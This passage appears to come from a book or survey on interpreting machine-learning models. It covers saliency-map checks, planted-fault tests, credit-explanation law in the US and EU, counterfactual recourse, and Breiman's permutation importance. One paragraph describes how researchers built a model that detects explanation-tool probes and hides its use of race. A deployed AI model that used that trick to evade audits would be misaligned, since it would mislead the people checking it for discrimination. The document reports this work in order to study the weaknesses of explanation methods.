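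The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. For some pictures, the older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tags were distinctive of horse pictures. The test pictures had them too, so relying on the tag did not lower the classifier's accuracy.

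The researchers then altered the pictures to test their reading of the maps. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but barely affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These tests are stronger evidence than the maps because they show directly that the tag affects the older classifier's output. The maps were useful for choosing which part of the picture to alter.

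Psychologists call such behaviour the Clever Hans phenomenon. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces, and he could not answer when he could not see a face.

Checking maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search. Their method, SpRAy, makes a relevance map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups similar ones. A person then looks at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. SpRAy found four groups for the older classifier's horse pictures, including two in which the classifier relied on tags in different positions. It also found a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the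 software filled in the borders of other pictures. The filling around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's output.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Attribution maps can lead researchers to a real, previously unknown fault, as they did with the tag. But a map that highlights a horse may look convincing simply because there is a horse in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the model has learned.

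They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change greatly. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the labels but does no better than chance on new images, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the right labels.

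Plain gradient maps passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it calculates the gradient backward through the network, failed. It produces much cleaner pictures, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

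Some other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, for instance, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the sum by the image. After the researchers had randomised several layers, people could still see the bird in its maps, because the multiplication keeps the outlines of the original picture. However, the signs of the values bore no relation to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. An engineer who judged the maps by eye could have missed that the network no longer worked.

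*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results of sanity checks depend on the images used. When pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced maps that picked out the right object and differed visibly from the maps of a random network. This finding weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation altogether, but it doesn't weaken the warning against judging a map by its looks.

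Researchers now commonly run this check when they propose a new method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, introduces an image classifier with built-in maps and reports that they change greatly when its weights are randomized. If a method fails the check, it is a poor choice for debugging, since its maps would look the same for a good model and a broken one. Even a method that passes may be of little help, because a map can depend on the model without making a particular fault visible to an engineer.

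### Tests with planted faults

The most direct way to test a debugging tool is to add a fault to a model and see whether the tool reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this with four kinds of fault in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They compared attribution maps from sound and faulty models, and also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

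| Planted fault | What the maps showed | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| Background gives away the label | Maps highlighted the background | Leaned against the model, but some still recommended it |
| 10% of training labels wrong | Maps of mislabelled images looked much the same as with correct labels | Rejected it, mainly because of its predictions |
| Trained weights reset to random values | Several methods gave nearly the same maps | Rejected it because of its predictions |
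| Images unlike the training data | Maps could look similar to those of a suitable model | Rejected it because of its predictions |

To create the background fault, the researchers trained a classifier on birds that all appeared against sky and dogs that all appeared against a bamboo forest. It could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal. All the methods tested, including LIME, gave weight to the background. Yet testers rejected this model less firmly than the models with other faults. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three types of map in the study, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but not all of them concluded that the model was unfit to sell.

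With the other faults, wrong predictions were enough to expose them. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be because people know what dogs look like. A tester who could not recognise a wrong answer, as with many medical images, might have relied more on the maps or missed the fault.

The husky study and the background test both used an easily visible fault that the researchers already knew about. An engineer usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight background blur. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that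 class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

When images contained the tag, the faulty models' maps highlighted it, but sound models' maps often did too. On the hand X-rays, the researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. Gradient maps scored 0.65 for the faulty model and 0.56 for the sound one, which ignored the tag. An engineer who saw the sound model's map might try to repair a fault that did not exist. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

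The researchers also compared sound and faulty models on X-rays without the tag, to simulate an engineer who happens not to look at an image that contains it. They concluded that the maps gave no clear warning of the fault, but their figures only partly support this. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers describe as weak, so the fault did alter the maps. However, an engineer with only one model would have no other maps to compare. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares faulty and sound models, and argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown cues after all.

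A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, is easier to interpret. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, and the researchers warned only some of them about possible false cues. Apart from a group with no explanations, participants saw one of three kinds. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several slightly altered copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as stripes. The third method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings:

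| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning. That is fair if the goal is to keep faulty models out of use, but SmoothGrad and TCAV did make people somewhat more doubtful of the faulty model, lowering its rating by a point without lowering the sound model's.

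Nobody had known about the horse tag before its discovery either, but it was visible and appeared in many of the pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined. They were also experts who followed up a strange map by editing the pictures, whereas the participants in the 2022 study had to reach a verdict from the explanations they were given. Attribution maps therefore seem most useful for suggesting experiments and least useful as a final inspection.

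Professional data scientists can misread these tools as well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used two of them to look for common problems in data and models. One tool trains GAMs, and the other, SHAP, produces feature attributions from Shapley values, a method from game theory. The researchers observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. Participants tended to overtrust and misuse the tools, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. The result applies to both readable models and post-hoc explanations. Caruana, who also worked on this study, had consulted doctors about the asthma rule, a safeguard that is lost when a data scientist accepts a graph because it looks professional.

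### Whether to use a black box at all

In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that searching for better explanations of black boxes is a mistake when decisions can seriously harm people. She applies this argument to finding faults. A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Researchers also tend to publish maps only for images that the network labelled correctly, which can give false confidence in both the map and the network.

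Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin reports that typing errors in these factors are common and have affected decisions about bail. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to allow for that separately, and cannot easily do so without knowing how the score works. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three learned rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS:

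1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. A defendant could quickly check the inputs, and a judge could easily see that the list does not use the current crime. The rules would still need scrutiny, since a readable list may be unfair or reflect whom the police choose to arrest, but critics could object to a particular rule.

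Rudin also explains why such models might often exist. A dataset is finite, so many different models usually fit it almost equally well. She calls the models with close to the best accuracy, for example within 5% of it, the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. She presents this as a theory, which doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists for any particular problem.

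Finding the readable model can be hard. The program that learned the three rules looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Someone also has to supply meaningful features and decide what makes a model readable in its field. Rudin thinks the extra work is worthwhile when the stakes are high. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also distinguishes high-stakes from low-stakes uses, and notes that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements.

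The pneumonia project supports her argument but also shows its drawback. In the 1990s, the doctors and researchers who chose a readable model gave up some accuracy, and on one dataset they gave up a lot. By 2015, there was a readable model as accurate as the black boxes. A gap in accuracy can therefore reflect the methods available at the time rather than the problem itself, but a hospital that has to choose a model now is limited to those that already exist.

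Simple models still fall short on some tasks. No short list of rules can recognise a tumour from raw pixels or translate a page of text, and limiting a model to a few pixels would make no sense. Rudin concedes that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, though she had not come across such a task. For images, she proposes networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. Such a network might call a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its face, chest and tail resemble those of known sparrows. In her group's experiments, these networks were as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but can't read its learned measure of similarity as they could read a rule.

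Even Rudin accepts that post-hoc explanations can find some faults. She describes a network for reading X-rays that was using the word "portable" printed on the images, and thinks that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this. The planted-fault tests suggest that she is probably right about a printed word, but that a post-hoc explanation would miss a cue as faint as a blur.

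For certain high-stakes decisions, she proposes a rule that nobody may use a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She would not leave the choice to the companies that sell the models, because a company can profit from a secret model without suffering the consequences of its mistakes. The rule would apply to scores like COMPAS. It would allow a black box that reads scans better than any interpretable model can, and engineers would still have to look for that black box's faults from the outside.

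## Explaining to meet legal duties

Rudin's rule about black boxes is a proposal, but American lenders have been legally required to explain their refusals since 1977. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to the lender's reasons, which took effect the next year. The U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* requires lenders to give specific reasons, including when they revoke credit or change the terms of an existing account.

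The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes the detailed rules, reviewed the purposes of this duty in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders who know they will have to explain a decision are less likely to discriminate. Applicants who know the reasons can try to improve their credit, or correct any wrong information the lender relied on.

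### What a refusal notice contains

Lawyers call a refusal an adverse action, and the letter reporting it an adverse action notice. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send one. The letter must state what the lender decided, name the federal agency that oversees the lender, and include a standard paragraph about discrimination. It must also either give the specific reasons or say that the applicant can request them within 60 days.

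The lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and they must be specific. It may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. The invented lender therefore could not satisfy the rule by telling the applicant only that their score of −1 was below zero.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must name factors it actually used and may not leave out a principal one, even if the applicant cannot see what that factor, such as the age of their car, has to do with repaying a loan. If one fact, such as a past bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it. If a model scores the application and a person then reviews it, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant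 failed.

Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, they can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time.

The hypothetical lender could comply by listing "income" and "missed payments" as its reasons. If the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, an applicant who has always paid on time will know that something is wrong. But the applicant would not learn how much more income would have made up for the missed payment.

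### How lenders draw reasons from a score

The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, and allows any other method that gives substantially similar results. Both start from the points that an applicant received for each factor and compare them with an average:

shortfall for a factor = average points in the comparison group − applicant's points

The comparison group can be either the applicants who only just passed or all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

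The refused applicant receives 2 points for an income of 40,000 and −1 for the missed payment. Suppose the people who only just passed had an average income of 46,000 and an average of 0.2 missed payments, while the averages for all applicants were 70,000 and 0.5.

| | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Average for those who just passed | 2.3 | −0.2 |
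| Shortfall against those who just passed | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average for all applicants | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The missed payment ranks first if the lender compares this applicant with people who barely got a loan, and income ranks first if it compares them with the typical applicant. Both rankings are faithful to the formula. This lender can list both factors, but a lender with twenty factors and room for four reasons may give different reasons depending on which group it chooses.

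These shortfalls are feature attributions. For a linear formula, the attribution tool SHAP gives the same numbers with the sign reversed, provided it treats the features as independent and uses all applicants as its comparison group.

The method works because a linear formula gives each factor its own points. A neural network doesn't, so a lender that uses one needs a post-hoc method to estimate the reasons for a decision, and has to show that the estimate is right.

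### Lenders that cannot explain their models

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender's duty to give specific reasons applies whatever technology the lender uses. A lender may not use an algorithm that is too complex for it to give accurate reasons, and not understanding its own model is no defence. In a note, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

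This standard is hard to meet because, as Rudin warned, even a surrogate model that correctly predicts a refusal may rely on different features from the original model and so give the applicant the wrong reasons.

The CFPB's sample letter has a checklist of reasons for refusing credit, such as too few credit references, and lenders commonly rely on it. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned that they may not do so when none of the listed reasons accurately describes why the model refused the applicant.

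Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed both circulars among them in June 2026. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) says the withdrawal may not be final because the agency is still reviewing which documents to keep.

The duty to give reasons did not change. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group, points out that the Act, the regulation and the official interpretation remain in place, and that the agency did not criticise the reasoning in any of the documents it withdrew. Since the official interpretation still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors used, it is hard to see how a lender could lawfully rely on a model if it cannot identify the reasons for the model's decisions. The agency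 justified the withdrawal partly by its plan to do less enforcement, so more enforcement will fall to states and to applicants who sue.

### The dispute over a European right to explanation

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only in certain circumstances, such as when a contract requires them or the person has consented. In those two cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

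Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how the input features relate to the predictions. Their paper popularized the phrase "right to explanation" among machine-learning researchers, many of whom cited the regulation as a reason to develop new methods.

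In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. They argued that the regulation guaranteed only the general kind of explanation.

Wachter and colleagues based their argument on the regulation's text, which mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, part of its preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a right by itself. The binding list of safeguards in Article 22 leaves out explanation, although legislators had considered including it. Article 15's phrase about meaningful information also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what companies must tell people about the data they collect. Companies often have to provide this information before making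 any decision, so they can only describe the system in general terms. Wachter and colleagues argued that the phrase should have the same meaning in Article 15.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, disagreed. They argued that information is "meaningful" if it helps a person act on it. Someone who has a right to contest a refusal but does not know the reasons for it has little to contest, so information that leaves them without those reasons is not meaningful.

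### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice of the EU decided the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information to understand her score. The company had told her that it gave certain personal details "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

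The Vienna court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

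The judges held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. They cited Recital 71 but relied mainly on the purpose of the information, which is to let a person express a view on the decision and contest it. A person cannot fully use those rights without understanding the reasons for the decision. The judges' reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles. It contradicts the central conclusion of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, because the right covers the result in an individual case.

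The judgment also requires the company to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The expert's list would therefore not have satisfied the law by itself, however faithful it was to the model. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that a company could explain how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.

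Companies often refuse to explain a score, claiming that the method is a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

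The right still depends on whether Article 22 covers the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A rating company can therefore owe an explanation for a phone operator's refusal. But if a loan officer treats the score as one piece of evidence and makes a real decision of her own, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

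### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's later AI Act covers some of these cases. Its *Article 86* applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right can cover a decision by a loan officer who uses a score, because the system does not have to decide alone. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so a case like CK's would remain under the GDPR.

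The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its date of application. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to credit scoring and other systems on the same list from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside those sections. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the August date still holds for provisions the amendment did not postpone.

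Article 86 therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use the right before then.

### Counterfactual explanations

Soon after denying that the GDPR created a right to explanation, Wachter and Mittelstadt joined Chris Russell to propose a kind of explanation that companies could offer anyway. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they gave the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The lender can give this explanation without publishing its model or teaching the applicant how it works.

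Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted these explanations to help a person understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show what they could change to get a different result in future.

To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for a case that is as similar as possible to the real one but receives the desired output. The search can be written as

argmin over x′ max over λ of [ λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

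Here x is the person's real data, x′ is an altered version of it, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The squared term penalises an x′ whose output is far from y′, and d penalises an x′ that is far from x. The weight of the squared term is λ. In practice, the computer finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend

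d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it puts features with different units on a common scale. The formula also favours counterfactuals that change few features, and these are easier to read.

For the refused applicant, who earns 40,000, y′ is 0, the lowest score that the lender approves. Suppose that the median absolute deviation is 10,000 for income and one for missed payments. If the computer may change only income, the search goes as follows:

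| λ | Best income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 58,000 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 59,800 | −0.01 |

The income approaches 60,000, where the score is −2 + 3 − 1 = 0 and the lender approves the loan. If the computer may change only missed payments, removing the one on record also brings the score to 0, since −2 + 2 − 0 = 0. That gives two valid counterfactuals:

- With an income of 60,000, you would have received the loan.
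- With no missed payments, you would have received the loan.

The income change has a distance of 2 and the missed-payments change has a distance of 1, so a search over both features would choose the missed-payments change. This result depends on the scale. If more than half of the lender's applicants had missed no payments, the median absolute deviation for missed payments would be zero, and the designer would have to choose another scale.

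Either statement helps the applicant understand the refusal without revealing the whole formula. The one about missed payments also gives grounds for contesting the refusal if the record is wrong. Wachter and colleagues found another possible ground when they tested their method on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-test scores and race. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which is direct evidence that the network's prediction depended on it. However, a model can use race even if a particular counterfactual does not change it.

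### Changes that nobody can make

The applicant can no longer make the missed payment on time, so the nearest counterfactual is useless as advice, though it is accurate and may help the applicant contest the decision. A 50% increase in income is possible for some applicants, but not for a pensioner with a fixed income of 40,000.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, studied this problem. They define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a different decision from a fixed model by changing features that are within their control. Their method looks for the cheapest action:

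minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) giving the desired result and a being in A(x)

The action a is a set of changes to the person's data, and A(x) contains the actions available to this person. The designer excludes features that nobody can change, such as age, and restricts others to one direction, since someone can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For the pensioner, A(x) allows no change to income and no reduction in missed payments, so no action in it leads to approval.

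For linear models, a standard optimisation program can either find the easiest action that would change an applicant's result or prove that none exists. An ordinary counterfactual search can't prove this, because it may fail to find an action that exists. The proof also lets an auditor count how many refused applicants have no way to change their result, which no single explanation would reveal.

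In experiments on credit data, Ustun and colleagues varied a penalty that makes a linear model use fewer features. Some settings with nearly the same error on held-out data differed in how many people had recourse and how difficult it was to obtain. A shorter formula is easier to read, but if it drops the features people could have changed, they have fewer ways to change the decision.

Even a change that an applicant can make may not have the promised effect. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that features do not correspond neatly to actions. An applicant who needs a higher income may change jobs, and a lender that also scores length of employment would then deduct points for the new job. The model must also stay the same while the applicant acts on the advice. If reaching an income of 60,000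 takes two years, the lender may have retrained its model and raised the requirement by then. Some models, like the confusing tree in the discussion of Freitas's argument, could also refuse the applicant again for earning more than the target.

They also criticise the way distance formulas make features comparable. A typical difference in income between applicants describes the lender's data and does not measure how hard it is for a particular person to earn more. To give better advice, the lender would need to know much more about the applicant's life, including facts the applicant may not want to share.

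### When the explainer has a reason to mislead

An engineer debugging a model wants an accurate explanation and usually produces it herself. But a rejected applicant gets an explanation from the company that rejected them, which may want to avoid a complaint or a lawsuit. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for many of the purposes lawmakers have in mind.

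They argue that a company can choose the explanation that suits it best and still not lie. Different post-hoc methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, and so can one method with different settings or comparison data. For a complex model there is usually no agreed correct explanation to judge them against. The company can therefore try several methods and send the applicant the result it prefers. The applicant sees only that explanation and cannot show that it is wrong.

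A company willing to deceive can also build a discriminatory model whose explanations look harmless. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both tools test a model on artificially altered cases, which often look different from real ones. The researchers trained a second model to recognise the artificial cases. Their combined system used race to decide about real people but switched to a harmless feature whenever it detected an artificial case, so the explanations attributed its decisions to that feature instead of race.

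Counterfactuals are a partial answer, because a regulator with access to the model can check them. But a lender can still choose a true counterfactual that suits its own interests. Suppose the lender suspects that the missed payment belongs to somebody else and does not want to reopen the file. It can mention only the income of 60,000. The regulator's check would confirm that statement, but the applicant would not learn about the suspected error.

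American law makes this evasion harder because a lender may not leave out a principal reason. In Europe, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment lets a court or data protection authority see material that the company wants to withhold from the applicant. Bordt and colleagues would reply that an examiner with full access to the model can test it directly and has little need for the company's explanation. That is a good argument for giving regulators access to models, but it does not help an applicant decide whether to complain. Even a short, incomplete list of reasons can be enough for that decision if it names the missed payment.

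In some cases, the two sides' interests also conflict less than the argument assumes. A lender loses money when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has some reason to want applicants to report errors in their records. This incentive is weak if errors are rare or expensive to investigate, and it disappears if the lender has discriminated deliberately.

A readable model would remove the need to choose among approximations, which further supports Rudin's position. The lender would still have some discretion, since even the invented lender can change the order of its reasons by choosing a different comparison group. Regulators could reduce that discretion by requiring every lender to use the same comparison group, or to publish its own before making any decisions.

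## Explaining to learn about the world

The loan officer, the engineer, the regulator and the refused applicant all need to know something about the lender's model, but the economist wants to learn about borrowers. Even if a perfectly faithful explanation shows that the model uses missed payments, she still has to establish whether missed payments matter in the world.

That step can go wrong even if the model predicts well. Another model might predict default equally well without using missed payments, or missed payments might only be a sign of something the lender did not record, such as a lost job. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that models are trained to find associations, and that an unobserved cause could always be responsible for both associated variables. Even the direction of an association can depend on which features the model includes. In a model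 of flu risk, vaccination might appear to raise the risk if the model lacks data on age or weak immunity, probably because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated. Adding those features could reverse the association. Lipton still hopes that interpreting models can give scientists hypotheses to test by experiment.

Craven had already listed discovery among his reasons for extracting rules from neural networks. The statistician Leo Breiman argued more boldly that people can learn about nature from black-box models.

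### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into outputs, such as survival or death. He wrote that people analyse data to predict future outputs and to learn about how nature connects them to the inputs. He estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to what he called the data modelling culture. They assume a formula for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression, and estimate its parameters. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well.

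Breiman objected that conclusions from an assumed formula are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". If the formula is a poor match for nature, those conclusions may be wrong, and the usual checks often fail to detect this. In his simulation with seven variables, standard tests did not reject a linear formula until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. He thought statisticians should judge a model by how well it predicts new cases.

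He also described the Rashomon effect, from which Rudin's Rashomon set takes its name. Someone who wants to predict an outcome from five out of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from. Many of the resulting formulas will have errors within 1% of the lowest, but they will differ in which variables appear to matter. The same happens with decision trees. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a very different tree with almost the same error. Rudin found this abundance of good models encouraging, but it should make a scientist cautious, because the model she reads may be only one of many that fit the data.

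Breiman proposed combining many models and then studying the combination. His preferred method, the random forest, trains many decision trees on random samples of the cases and lets them vote. Each tree considers only a random selection of features at each branching point. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The F did not worry him, because he thought the goal was "not interpretability, but accurate information", and that people could get this information without tracing how the trees voted.

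### How permutation importance works

Breiman's main tool for this was permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature's values are scrambled. For a random forest, it works as follows:

1. Train each tree on a random sample of the cases, and keep the cases that the sample left out.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the left-out cases, so that each patient gets some other patient's value. The feature keeps its usual range but loses its connection with the outcome.
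3. Run the altered cases down the tree and record its answers.
4. After doing this for every tree, compare the forest's error rate with its error rate on the unaltered cases.

The importance of feature j is then

importance(j) = (error with j shuffled − original error) ÷ original error

If shuffling a feature raises the error from 12% to 18%, its importance is 50%.

Breiman tried this on the records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 had died. There were 19 features, which he referred to by number. These are the percentages of patients that different methods misclassified:

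| Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 17.4 |
| Logistic regression, features 7 and 11 only | 22.9 |
| Random forest, all features | 12.3 |
| Random forest, feature 12 only | 14.3 |
| Random forest, feature 17 only | 14.3 |

Features 7 and 11 looked most important in the logistic regression, but a model with only those two did worse than predicting that everyone survives. Permutation importance picked out features 12 and 17 instead. Either one alone gave the forest most of its accuracy, and using both was no better because they were highly correlated.

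Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data. The hepatitis example supports part of this claim, since a model that barely beats a constant guess is a poor guide to which variables matter. But the forest classified only about eight more patients correctly than logistic regression did. Accuracy also cannot protect against every mistake, as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data showed.

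### What the replies objected to

In one of four replies that the journal printed with the essay, the British statistician David Cox distinguished predictions about cases like those in the data from predictions about changed conditions. A black box may forecast floods well a few hours ahead. But predicting how much cancer would fall if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays requires some understanding of the underlying process, because the data do not contain that situation. Cox wanted models that described possible causes, though he thought a single type of study could rarely establish a cause.

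Bradley Efron, who had worked on the hepatitis data, agreed that prediction is sometimes enough, as when the post office needs a program to read handwritten addresses. But he said that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. He also asked in what sense feature 12, 17 or 19 was "important". When he and a colleague had repeated their analysis on random samples of the patients, feature 12 or 17 came up in 60% of the samples, and feature 19 in 59%.

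Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, doubted that anyone could measure a feature's importance. In his experience, if a feature was important in one black box, somebody could build an equally accurate model without it. Importance would then be a property of a particular model and its choice of inputs. Breiman conceded in his rejoinder that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition, but maintained that the more accurate a model was, the more people could trust the features it picked out.

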